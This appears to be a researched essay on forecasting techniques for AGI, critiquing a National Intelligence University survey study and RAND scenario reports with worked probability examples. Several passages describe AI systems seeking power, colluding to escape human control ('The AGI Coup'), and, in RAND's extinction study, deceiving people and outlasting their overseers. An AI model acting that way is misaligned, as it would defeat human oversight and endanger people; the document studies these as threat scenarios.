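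The colleagues might have accepted the argument in a high-impact/low-probability paper, because they could still have called the outcome unlikely. The analyst would have defined the outcome as a single German state and set out a route to it in which East Germans leave in large numbers through another communist country, the government loses control of the streets, and Soviet troops stay in their barracks. The trigger could have been a Soviet ally opening its border with the West, as Hungary did with Austria that year. The most important indicator was that the Soviet Union did not intervene.

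Indicators help only if analysts decide beforehand what they will do when one appears. Davis recorded how a supervisor of military analysts explained the failure to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. His team knew war was possible but decided not to issue a warning until it saw a certain sign. When the sign came, the team decided to wait for another, and then for a third, by which time the war had started. A written list of signs would not have prevented this by itself, but a commitment beside each one ("if this happens, we tell the minister that the estimate has risen") would have made the delay harder to excuse.

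### How the routes add up

Both procedures produce routes to the event, and people are bad at judging how likely a route is. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so three events that are each 70 per cent likely make a scenario that is about 34 per cent likely. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer warned that many people instead take a rough average, which would give 70 per cent. Adding a believable detail can make the story seem more likely to them, although every added event that might not happen makes it less likely.

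Take a route of four steps. Let p₁ be the probability of the first step, p₂ the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. If each is 0.5, then

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625

Someone who averages the probabilities of the steps will estimate an even chance when the true figure is about 6 per cent. This error makes a single vivid route seem much more likely than it is.

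Now suppose that there are three routes of this kind and that they are independent, so that progress along one reveals nothing about the others. The event happens if any of them is completed:

P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ ≈ 0.18

The error now tends to be an underestimate. An analyst who correctly multiplies the probabilities along only the best-known route gets 6 per cent, about a third of the total. Routes that nobody has thought of would raise the total further.

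Real routes are seldom independent, because they often share their opening steps before dividing. In the table, each route has a 6.25 per cent chance, and only the number of opening steps shared by all three varies.

| Opening steps in common | Chance that at least one route is completed | Same chance after one route's opening step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| One | 16.5% | 33.0% |
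| Two | 14.5% | 28.9% |
| Three | 10.9% | 21.9% |
| All four | 6.3% | 12.5% |

The more steps the routes share, the less each extra route adds to the total probability, and three routes that share every step count as one. If instead completing one route ruled out the others, the total would be 18.75 per cent, only slightly above the figure for independent routes.

The last column matters more for warning. Seeing one opening step raises the total from 17.6 to 23.1 per cent when the routes are independent, but doubles it when all three routes share that step. A team with limited time should therefore look first for a step that several routes share.

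Dependence between the steps within a route can matter even more. Suppose a route has four steps, and each depends on whether AI systems have good research judgement, which the analysts think as likely as not. Each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the systems have good judgement and 10 per cent if they do not, so each step taken alone has a 50 per cent chance. But success at one step is evidence of good judgement and raises the chance of the next to 82 per cent. The whole route therefore has a probability of (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2, or about 33 per cent, whereas multiplying the four separate estimates would give about 6 per cent. If three such routes all depend on the same unknown, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48 per cent.

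### A sudden jump from automated AI research

The minister's team can try both techniques on an event that its baseline excludes. The event is that, before the end of 2028, one company's best AI system improves in three months by as much as the leading systems did over the previous two years, mainly because of research that the company's own AI did. The team calls this "very unlikely", which on ODNI's scale means 5 to 20 per cent. Other analysts might call it likely, and neither technique includes a step for deciding who is right. As before, the team, its routes and its numbers are invented, but RAND has published real high-impact scenarios for AGI.

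For the what-if analysis, the team assumes that it is 1 March 2028 and the jump took place over the winter. It works backwards:

- In February, outside testers confirmed the gain. The company must have finished training the system by about December.
- To train it, the company needed a much better method, which its AI systems had found during the autumn by running thousands of small experiments.
- To run that many experiments, the systems needed chips. In the summer, the company must have moved chips from serving customers to internal research.
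- Its managers would have done this only if they trusted the systems to choose experiments with little supervision. They probably gained that trust in the spring, when the systems beat the company's researchers in an internal trial.
- The trigger was a rival's release in May, which persuaded the managers to stop reviewing each experiment.

Each stage should leave traces, and these are the indicators that the what-if analysis yields:

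- The company limits customers' use of its systems although demand has not risen.
- It loosens its internal rules on which experiments need a person's approval.
- Its researchers stop publishing on a subject where they had been active.
- Its small training runs match results that used to need far larger ones.

By working backward, the team also realizes for the first time that an event can surprise a government even though the people who caused it saw it develop gradually. In this chain, most of the change happened inside the company between spring and December, but outsiders did not see it until February.

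For the high-impact/low-probability analysis, the team returns to the present and keeps its judgment that the event is "very unlikely". It explains that the event still deserves attention because a rival government that had planned on having years to respond would have only weeks. The team then describes three ways the event could happen. In a *research loop*, each system helps build a better one, and the intervals between them shrink. In a *single discovery*, an AI-run search finds one method that lets existing chips do much more. In a *hidden backlog*, the company improves its systems steadily but releases nothing, then shows everything at once.

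The routes share a first step because they all need AI systems that can choose useful experiments with little help. The team gives each route four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, so the second row of the table applies. The total probability is 16.5 per cent, which fits the team's original "very unlikely". If the shared step happens, the total rises to 33 per cent, and the team will have to change "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

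Possible triggers include a rival's release and new export controls that force a company to get more out of the chips it has. This analysis yields a watch list arranged by route:

- *All routes:* AI systems choose experiments as well as senior researchers do in a blind comparison.
- *Research loop:* the interval between a company's successive internal models shortens twice in a row.
- *Single discovery:* the cost of reaching a fixed score on a hard test falls by more in one quarter than in the whole previous year.
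- *Hidden backlog:* a company that used to release every few months goes quiet while its spending on chips keeps rising.
- *Deflecting factors:* promising small experiments fail when the company repeats them at full scale, or the systems' proposals wait months for chips.

The two lists overlap because they concern the same event. The indicators from the what-if analysis are steps in one scenario, so a missing step is evidence against that scenario but provides little evidence about the others. The watch list covers several routes to the event and also includes signs that would lower the estimate.

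Companies can keep most of the facts on both lists secret. The lists will also produce false alarms, because the event is rare and its indicators have other causes. Suppose the limit on customers' use has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the jump is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If the team starts with a 16.5 per cent probability of the jump, it would see that indicator about 27 per cent of the time, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases no jump would follow. Schelling wrote that one cause of surprise is an alarm that has gone off so often that somebody has disconnected it.

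### What the minister still does not know

The minister will ask how likely the jump is. A what-if analysis gives no estimate, because the team set that question aside at the start. The high-impact/low-probability paper contains an estimate, but the team already had it before the exercise. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route, which is not part of the guide's method, tests whether the estimate fits the team's other beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are correct. If the team had given each step a probability of 70 per cent instead of 50, the total would have risen from 16.5 to about 50 per cent, and the team has no past cases to show which probability is more accurate for the steps.

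The team also can't safely treat its own reaction to the exercise as evidence of how likely the event is. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer noted that building a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable. A team that ends the exercise more worried may have learned something, or may be more worried only because it spent so long imagining the event.

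Friedman and Zeckhauser name the two ways a report can fail here. In *consequence neglect*, analysts attend to how likely each outcome is and too little to how much it would matter. In *probability neglect*, they do the reverse. Both techniques are remedies for consequence neglect, but giving a minister a what-if paper without an accompanying estimate risks probability neglect. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts list the possible outcomes together, each with its probability and consequences. They found that US agencies rarely did so. Of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994, only one discussed more than two outcomes and gave their probabilities in numbers.

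An estimate of likelihood also needs to state the period it covers. Heuer gave the example of an event with a 5 per cent chance of happening in the coming month and a 60 per cent chance over a year, which he calculated by adding up the twelve monthly chances. If 5 per cent is the chance in each month given that the event has not yet happened, the chance over the year is 46 per cent. By either calculation, an event described as "unlikely at this time" can have about even odds of happening within a year.

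Some of the disappointment comes from giving policymakers work intended mainly for analysts. Davis, in the essay Bruce reprinted, wrote that analysts are the main audience for this kind of challenge and that they usually keep their original judgement afterwards. According to a December 2022 article from the CIA, policymakers may be grateful for a what-if paper that widens their view, but they will still ask for a prediction.

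The minister can sometimes decide without a precise probability. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would avert £50 million of damage if the jump happened. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the jump is above 2 per cent, so it makes no difference whether the chance is 6 or 18 per cent. If the precaution would avert only £10 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The decision then depends on which figure is right, and neither technique can establish that.

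## What futures did National Intelligence University researchers build for advanced AI?

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked specialists for probabilities, whereas the minister's team had to invent its own. They used the answers to build four futures in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which teaches staff of the US intelligence agencies. They state on the first page that the opinions are their own and not the position of the university, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or the US government.

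The study also reflects the state of AI in 2022. The three researchers were impressed by Google's PaLM, which could explain its reasoning in text, OpenAI's picture generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Specialists disagreed about where AI was heading, so the researchers tried to cover the range of plausible futures rather than predict one.

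### Fourteen drivers and two questions

The researchers chose fourteen drivers in three groups. Six concern the technology: how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, how widely it spreads, which methods it uses, what speeds it up, and when it arrives. Three concern its surroundings: competition between states and companies, the most serious kind of risk, and the hardest technical safety problem. The last five concern control: who develops advanced AI first, in which region, under what international rules, under what company safety standards, and whether existing safety techniques still work on it.

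Each driver has three or four states. Speed, which the researchers call the transition or takeoff, has four. A slow takeoff takes decades. Two moderate kinds take months or years. In one, progress catches society by surprise, and in the other, rivals see it coming and compete to get there first. In a fast takeoff, a system at about human level improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

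The researchers adapted a version of morphological analysis by David Blauvelt, Adam Jungdahl and Stacy Closson, whose chapter came out the same year in *Red Teaming for Operational Planners*. Usually a small group of experts works through the combinations together. Kilian and colleagues thought AI was too contested for that, so they ran a survey instead.

Respondents rated how likely each state was and how much it would affect society and security if it happened. The researchers received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many specialists found harder to judge. They looked for respondents in universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence, and groups that study existential risk. They also used forums and conferences on the dangers of AI, where regular participants probably expect more from the technology, and fear it more, than most computer scientists do.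 Respondents with only basic knowledge gave scattered ratings, while the more experienced ones stayed closer to the average.

These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Driver | State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AGI | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Takeoff | Moderate, competitive | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Takeoff | Fast | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Arrival | Under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
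| Arrival | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arrival | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Spread | Several leading companies | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Spread | One laboratory or programme | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Methods | Current ones, scaled up | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Methods | Current ones plus something new | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Competition | Arms race | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Region | US or Western Europe | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Region | Asia-Pacific | 0.54 | 0.66 |

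Impact here means something close to disruption. International cooperation on AI scored only 0.13, although it could greatly improve the world.

At least one rating is hard to explain. The appendix defines an "AI ecology" as a network of interacting systems that reach human and superhuman ability in many fields. Respondents gave it an impact of 0.32, less than the 0.41 they gave to AI that barely improves on the systems of 2022. Perhaps many reacted to the harmless-sounding label rather than the definition.

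### From 15 million combinations to 1,120 pairs

Four of the drivers have four states and ten have three, so the number of complete combinations is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

This makes 46 states, although the paper gives the total as 47.

The researchers worked with pairs of states, such as AGI with a competitive takeoff, rather than searching through 15 million futures. For each pair, they averaged the two likelihood ratings and, separately, the two impact ratings, which gave the pair a position on a chart of likelihood against impact. The k-means algorithm then sorted the pairs into four clusters, a number the researchers chose. It places four centres on the chart, assigns each pair to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its pairs, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The researchers matched each state to the cluster where it scored highest.

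Before clustering, they ran the usual consistency check and reported that 1,120 pairs of states remained. That number is suspiciously high, because the 46 states form only 981 pairs across different drivers. The appendix also defines three routes to superintelligence, and if these count as a fifteenth driver, the total rises to 1,119, one short of the reported figure. The check therefore seems to have removed almost nothing except pairs within the same driver, so it would have allowed a future in which AI barely improves and also reaches superintelligence within hours.

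The averages cause a second problem. Take these two pairs:

- A fast takeoff (likelihood 0.45, impact 0.88) with international cooperation (0.37 and 0.13).
- A moderate, uncontrolled takeoff (0.55 and 0.60) with AI that barely improves (0.27 and 0.41).

The first would be one of the strangest weeks in history and the second contradicts itself, but both have an average likelihood of 0.41 and an average impact of 0.505. They therefore occupy the same point on the chart, and a clustering method that uses only those two numbers can't tell them apart. The clusters group states with similar scores, whether or not one state would make another more likely.

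Kilian and colleagues looked for connections between the drivers by calculating how closely their ratings moved together. The highest correlation was 0.994, between the most serious kind of risk and the hardest safety problem. In a network of these correlations, they found two communities of states, one leaning towards slow and widely spread progress and the other towards fast takeoff, arms races and weak governance. They suggest that analysts could build indicators on these links. But the correlations reflect the raters' opinions. Someone who is gloomy about AI in general will rate both kinds of danger as likely, so the two ratings will move together even if neither danger causes the other.

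### The four futures

The researchers wrote a narrative for each cluster, in rising order of impact.

In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the large AI companies lose their lead. Cyberattacks are the main danger. An individual or a small group in the US or Europe finds a promising new method, perhaps through quantum computing, but advanced AI arrives only after about 2062. The researchers rated this future low-impact and moderately likely, and clearly preferred it to the others.

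The researchers called *Accelerating Change* their middle-of-the-road future. Western technology companies buy up their rivals until they have more power than many countries. Several countries have moderately capable AI, and it changes society faster than institutions can respond. The main driver of progress is embodiment, meaning AI that learns through a real or simulated body. Safety standards improve despite the rivalry. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062, and most of the conditions in this future scored 0.5 or more for likelihood.

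*Shadow Intelligent Networks* has the same dates. Many limited AI systems exchange information across networks and together become able to do things that none could do alone. The researchers modelled this future on Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services, in which general ability comes from a large collection of specialised systems. The danger is that the network as a whole starts to behave in ways nobody intended. The researchers rated this future between "somewhat" and "very" likely, with wide variation among its states, and rated its impact as low. They also thought this future and *Accelerating Change* were the closest to the path AI was on in 2022.

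In *Emergence*, the most extreme scenario, a power in East or South Asia is in an arms race, treats AI as a strategic asset, and brings its companies under government control. Current methods keep improving until someone finds a way to get far more out of existing chips. A fast takeoff follows inside a single programme before 2042. The system may seek power, acquiring resources and influence that its developers did not intend it to have. The researchers judged *Emergence* "somewhat unlikely", the least likely of the four scenarios, and the highest in impact.

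Respondents rated single states rather than whole futures, and the researchers derived the futures' ratings from the state ratings.

### What the scores do not measure

The paper's own example of a pair score is AGI with a competitive takeoff. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and the takeoff 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these are probabilities, that is impossible. Both things cannot happen more often than AGI happens, so the joint probability is at most 0.51. If the two are independent, it is

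0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28

It could be as low as 0.06, the smallest possible overlap between two events with these probabilities. The survey had no questions about pairs of events, so its results can't show where the value lies between 0.06 and 0.51.

This averaging is the error Heuer warned about, and it gets worse as a scenario adds more conditions. *Accelerating Change* and *Emergence* each specify a state for speed, spread, arrival date, source of acceleration, competition and region. The average likelihood of the six states is 0.64 for *Accelerating Change* and 0.50 for *Emergence*, which makes the first look about a quarter more likely. Multiplying the six ratings gives 6.4 per cent and 1.5 per cent, which makes the first more than four times as likely. Multiplication assumes the states are independent, which is certainly wrong here, since an arms race would probably bring the date forward.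 Even so, the averages give a poor idea of how much the two futures might differ in likelihood.

The single ratings are not ordinary probabilities either. Advanced AI can arrive in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or later (or never), so the probabilities of the three periods should add up to at most 1. Their ratings add up to 0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.51, and the four ratings for takeoff add up to 1.88.

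The arrival ratings may add up to 151 per cent partly because the periods overlap. The appendix puts the first before 2040 and the second between 2035 and 2070, so an arrival in 2037 counts towards both. The instructions probably mattered more. The researchers described the task as ranking and told respondents to judge each state independently, which gave them no reason to make their answers add up to 100 per cent. Dividing each rating by 1.51 brings the total to 100 per cent (28, 44 and 28), but nobody knows whether the respondents would have accepted those figures.

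Kilian and colleagues nevertheless report the ratings as percentages. They take the low scores for a fast takeoff and for control by one laboratory as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the older picture, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, of a single system rapidly reaching superintelligence. The ranking supports that interpretation, but if respondents meant 0.45 as a probability, it is high for an event that would take days at most and change everything.

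The ratings are more useful for ranking. Respondents apparently thought several companies were more likely to share the lead than one laboratory was to hold it (0.66 against 0.38), and they expected current methods to need some addition (0.72 against 0.50). The impact ratings can help analysts choose subjects for high-impact/low-probability analysis. A fast takeoff is the clearest candidate because it had the highest impact rating of any state and a likelihood rating below the middle of the scale. Arms races and power-seeking AI scored above 0.8 for impact and about two-thirds for likelihood, so on these ratings they belong in the ordinary forecast.

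A second survey with the same questions could also show whether opinions had changed. The respondents would need to be similar, because a sample with more computer scientists and fewer people from safety forums might give different ratings even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The futures beside late 2026

The respondents rated artificial general intelligence as slightly less likely to arrive in under 20 years than in either of the other two periods. But the evidence as of November 2026 strongly suggests it will arrive within that first period.

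Some of this evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A pseudonymous writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times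 could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with the company's permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central finding that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence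 that METR had found most informative.

That assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if it could hire the best people in the world instead. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would more than satisfy the 2022 study's definition, which requires only that AI can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can, and would arrive twelve years before the end of the study's earliest period.

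Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes forecasts of this kind by comparing them with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. AI also does worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful.

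These objections matter a great deal when choosing between 2027 and 2030, but less in the comparison with *Emergence*, whose period runs to about 2040. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer, but even a delay several times as long would leave AI inside the earliest period.

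*Emergence* therefore fits late 2026 on its date but not on its takeoff, which happens within days. A doubled rate of research over a year fits the moderate, competitive takeoff in the study's *Accelerating Change* scenario. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against conflating the date with the takeoff. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. More capable AI supplies more research labour, but that labour may not keep producing better AI, because experiments need chips and a shortage of them could slow progress later. Even if progress does accelerate, it need not be fast in the study's sense. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model of Davidson's takes about a year to reach superintelligence even when the feedback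 is strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

The origin of the AI in *Emergence* does not fit these assessments at all. It comes from one programme in Asia, whereas the leading systems in the assessments come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China appears in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues mainly as a country that could probably steal the recipe for training such a system.

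The respondents did not make this mistake. They rated the US and Western Europe the most likely place of origin, at 0.78, the highest likelihood in the survey. They gave a Western origin an impact of 0.20 and an Asian origin 0.66. Clustering by score would tend to group Asia with the other high-impact states and the West with the lower-impact ones, which is probably why *Emergence* is set in Asia. The impact ratings may reflect little more than where the respondents lived and whom they distrusted, a problem of priors that affects every technique in this family.

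Whether recent progress fits the current-methods state or the hybrid state depends on what counts as a current method. In the current-methods state, the machine learning of 2022 can scale up all the way to AGI, while in the hybrid state it needs something more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. One analyst could count it as a current method because it existed long before 2022, while another could count it as the addition that the hybrid state requires.

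If the first analyst is right, then as of late 2026 artificial general intelligence is less than 20 years away and will be developed in the West with current methods, in a competitive takeoff. Of the original 15,116,544 combinations, 139,968 match this description. None of the four published futures does, because the only one with an early arrival date also has a fast takeoff in Asia. The list of drivers was wide enough to include something very like the present, but the researchers left it out when they reduced the combinations to four.

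### Why one outcome cannot score the method

The date that now looks most likely is the one the study rated least likely, at 0.42. This does not by itself show that the study failed, because many events that well-calibrated respondents rate at 0.42 do happen.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the respondents are well calibrated or that they are too cautious about AI, with the events they rate at 0.42 really happening 70 per cent of the time. If advanced AI arrives early, the odds shift by a ratio of 70 to 42 towards the second explanation, raising its probability from 50 per cent to about 63. That is useful evidence, but not enough to justify abandoning a method.

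The other thirteen drivers do not provide thirteen more independent tests, because they all describe the same world, and a single cause such as cheap chips could affect the date, the speed and the number of competitors together. The AI that the study's arrival dates refer to also does not exist yet, and forecasts of AI can change quickly. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues had published models of AI progress far more detailed than a survey of 79 people. Even the most aggressive of these models gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied.

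The respondents also supplied the arrival ratings that the morphological analysis used as inputs. If those ratings were too cautious, a two-by-two matrix or a cone of plausibility built on the same opinions would have started with the same error. Testing whether the method itself helped would have required giving the same respondents a different method in 2022 and comparing the resulting futures.

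## How have think tanks and governments used these techniques on AGI?

Kilian and colleagues turned specialists' opinions into scores and used an algorithm to group them. RAND's later report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), instead drew on interviews with 26 experts. It presents eight scenarios about which countries would gain or lose power if AGI arrived, without giving a probability for any of them.

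### Assumption-based planning at RAND

The study drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND researchers published in 1993. Planners take an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, pick out those that could fail, and name signposts, which are events that would show an assumption starting to fail. For example, a government might plan to stay ahead in AI by refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival. This plan depends on the rival being unable to make such chips itself, so a signpost would be a factory in the rival's country producing them in large numbers.

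Pavel and colleagues reversed the method because there was no plan for them to test. They wrote the futures first and then spelled out the assumptions behind each. They took as given that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

They began with academic work on AI and geopolitics, found little theory there, and added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. Then they drafted scenarios, tested them in the interviews and revised them. They chose the futures with the largest effects over the most likely ones, and included tail risks, which are unlikely events with extreme consequences. They reasoned that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

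High-impact/low-probability analysis rests on the same reasoning, but the analyst tells the reader that the event is unlikely. Pavel and colleagues described their eight futures only as "perhaps unlikely" and didn't sort them by likelihood. One is the future they say many policymakers and technologists hope for, and another is a takeover by machines. The study doesn't show whether they thought these two were equally unlikely.

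Pavel and colleagues published their interview questions, including one that asked which of the draft scenarios the expert thought most likely. Their summary of the interviews covers the themes that came up but gives no count of the answers to that question. Although 26 opinions would not have made a forecast, a count would have shown readers which scenarios the experts took seriously.

The experts may also have anchored on the draft scenarios, which they saw before being asked what else policymakers should consider. They were later asked what would follow if private companies led AI development, and what would follow if the US government took it over. Pavel and colleagues then reported that experts regularly named the centralisation of AGI development as an important influence on the outcome. The questions had steered the experts towards this answer, though they may well have believed it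 anyway.

Before the interviews, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) had already sorted four scenarios by who controls AI: American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations, or an international consortium.

### Eight scenarios and one driver

The 2025 study crosses two degrees of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes:

| Outcome | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
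|---|---|---|
| **The US gains** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.* The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips to keep up. | *The New '90s.* AGI favours attackers, so Washington controls it directly. Rivals fall more than a year behind. |
| **US adversaries gain** | *Cold War 2.* The US and China build roughly equal AGI, and the US loses its clear lead. | *Authoritarian Advantage.* AGI suits surveillance states. China spreads its systems abroad while the US copes with unemployment and unrest. |
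| **Both lose** | *The Wild Frontier.* AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all have it. | *The AGI Coup.* AI systems work together, escape human control and run much of global policy. |
| **Development halts** | *The Corked Bottle.* After an AI accident, the powers sign a treaty restricting AGI. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing.* China fears falling behind for good and may turn to force, perhaps over Taiwan. |

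The scenarios can't show that centralisation is "a crucial determinant of the geopolitical outcomes", although Pavel and colleagues wrote that they designed them to demonstrate this. Every outcome appears once in each column, so learning that one developer leads doesn't rule out any of the four outcomes. Because every cell is filled, the table would look the same however much centralisation affected the outcomes.

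To show that centralisation matters, an analyst needs to estimate how much it changes the chance of a given outcome. Suppose one analyst thinks the US has a 50 per cent chance of gaining power if one developer leads and a 20 per cent chance if several race. A second analyst puts the chance at 35 per cent either way. They disagree about whether centralisation matters, but both could use RAND's eight scenarios unchanged.

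The written assumptions suggest that the scenarios' outcomes depend heavily on other drivers. *The New '90s* and *The AGI Coup* are in the same column, and the main difference between them is whether people can control the AI they build. *Authoritarian Advantage* depends on AGI giving dictators reliable information and precise surveillance, which could happen with one developer or ten. The difficulty of controlling AGI, which Pavel and colleagues wrote underlies all eight scenarios, could have been an axis of the table.

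The columns are also less distinct than their labels suggest. *The AGI Coup* is classed as centralised, but several companies race to build AGI in it, and two countries crowd out everyone else in *Cold War 2*, which is classed as decentralised. The outcomes have similar problems. Development has supposedly halted in *The Corked Bottle*, yet the US and China both keep funding it in breach of the treaty. *Cold War 2* is classed as a gain for America's adversaries even though the two sides end up level. It would fit better under a fifth outcome, in which both powers rise relative to the rest of the world, but Pavel and colleagues merged that outcome into the first two.

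Centralisation may still be crucial, because a single developer can withhold a dangerous system. With many developers, the least careful one may release it, and nobody can recall software after people have copied it. But Pavel and colleagues acknowledged that causation runs in both directions. A powerful United States might use export controls to limit the number of developers, and might also succeed for other reasons, such as its wealth. Centralisation and American success would then appear together even if centralisation did little to cause that success.

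Another assumption is that governments can influence centralisation at all, and RAND's view on this changed. The 2023 paper argued that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear technology controllable and that computing power is widely available. By 2025, Pavel and colleagues treated chip export controls as a possible way to determine how many developers there would be. Several of the eight scenarios depend on these controls working, so a reader who still holds the 2023 view has reason to give those scenarios less weight.

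Pavel and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They did not try to cover every possible future, and they warned that their assumptions could prove false. They had interviewed mainly AI experts, who might pay too much attention to the technology and whose shared blind spots could have passed into the scenarios. The study is also limited because it assumes that AGI is possible and transformative. All eight scenarios describe what might follow from AGI or from the race to build it, so they do not help a minister judge whether to expect AGI.

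One axis of this table is the outcome itself, whereas both axes of the minister's matrix were drivers. Each of the table's eight cells is therefore a short what-if analysis, in which a list of assumptions answers a question such as how the US could have lost power to China in a world with one leading developer.

The study is weaker on indicators. Pavel and colleagues said they had used assumption-based planning to find important signposts, but they follow each scenario with a discussion of assumptions and do not list events to watch for. They come closest in *The Corked Bottle*, where governments look for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth as signs that a rival is cheating. An analyst could easily turn many of the assumptions into indicators. For example, *The New '90s* assumes that foreign developers are more than a year behind, so a gap that shrinks to three months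 would be evidence against that scenario.

### Playing through the day after

RAND has also turned what-if analysis into a live exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of "Day After" AGI exercises. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser then leads them through its implications. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of these simulations for officials, business leaders, academics and foreign partners.

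The format makes the event hard to dismiss, but as in a written what-if analysis, a group can finish without discussing how likely the event is. Similarly, the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could shape competition between the US and China without judging whether or when AGI will emerge.

### RAND's study of human extinction

A separate RAND team studied a far more extreme event, human extinction caused by AI. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold, but one convincing scenario would refute it.

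The team defined the event strictly. The collapse of civilisation did not count, only the death of every human being. They also set aside whether an AI would want to do this and asked only whether it could succeed. They then examined three routes:

- *Nuclear war.* The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
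- *Engineered disease.* The team could not rule this out. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, and something would have to reach them.
- *Deliberate heating of the planet.* Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

The second route shows why the team thought extinction so difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive out of roughly 8 billion, a disease would have to spare just one person in 1.6 million.

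The third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of it as a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers could not say what AI would contribute to it. The exercise therefore weakened the hypothesis more than Vermeer's reassuring tone might suggest.

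The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are dead. As with the steps of a route, these requirements offer less protection if they tend to occur together. For example, an AI that could run factories without people would probably also be good at deceiving people.

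The routes can also reinforce each other. The Sociable quotes the researchers' example of a disease that need not be so lethal if nuclear weapons then strike the surviving population centres. Adding up the chances of three separate routes would leave out cases where a combination succeeds but each route alone would fail.

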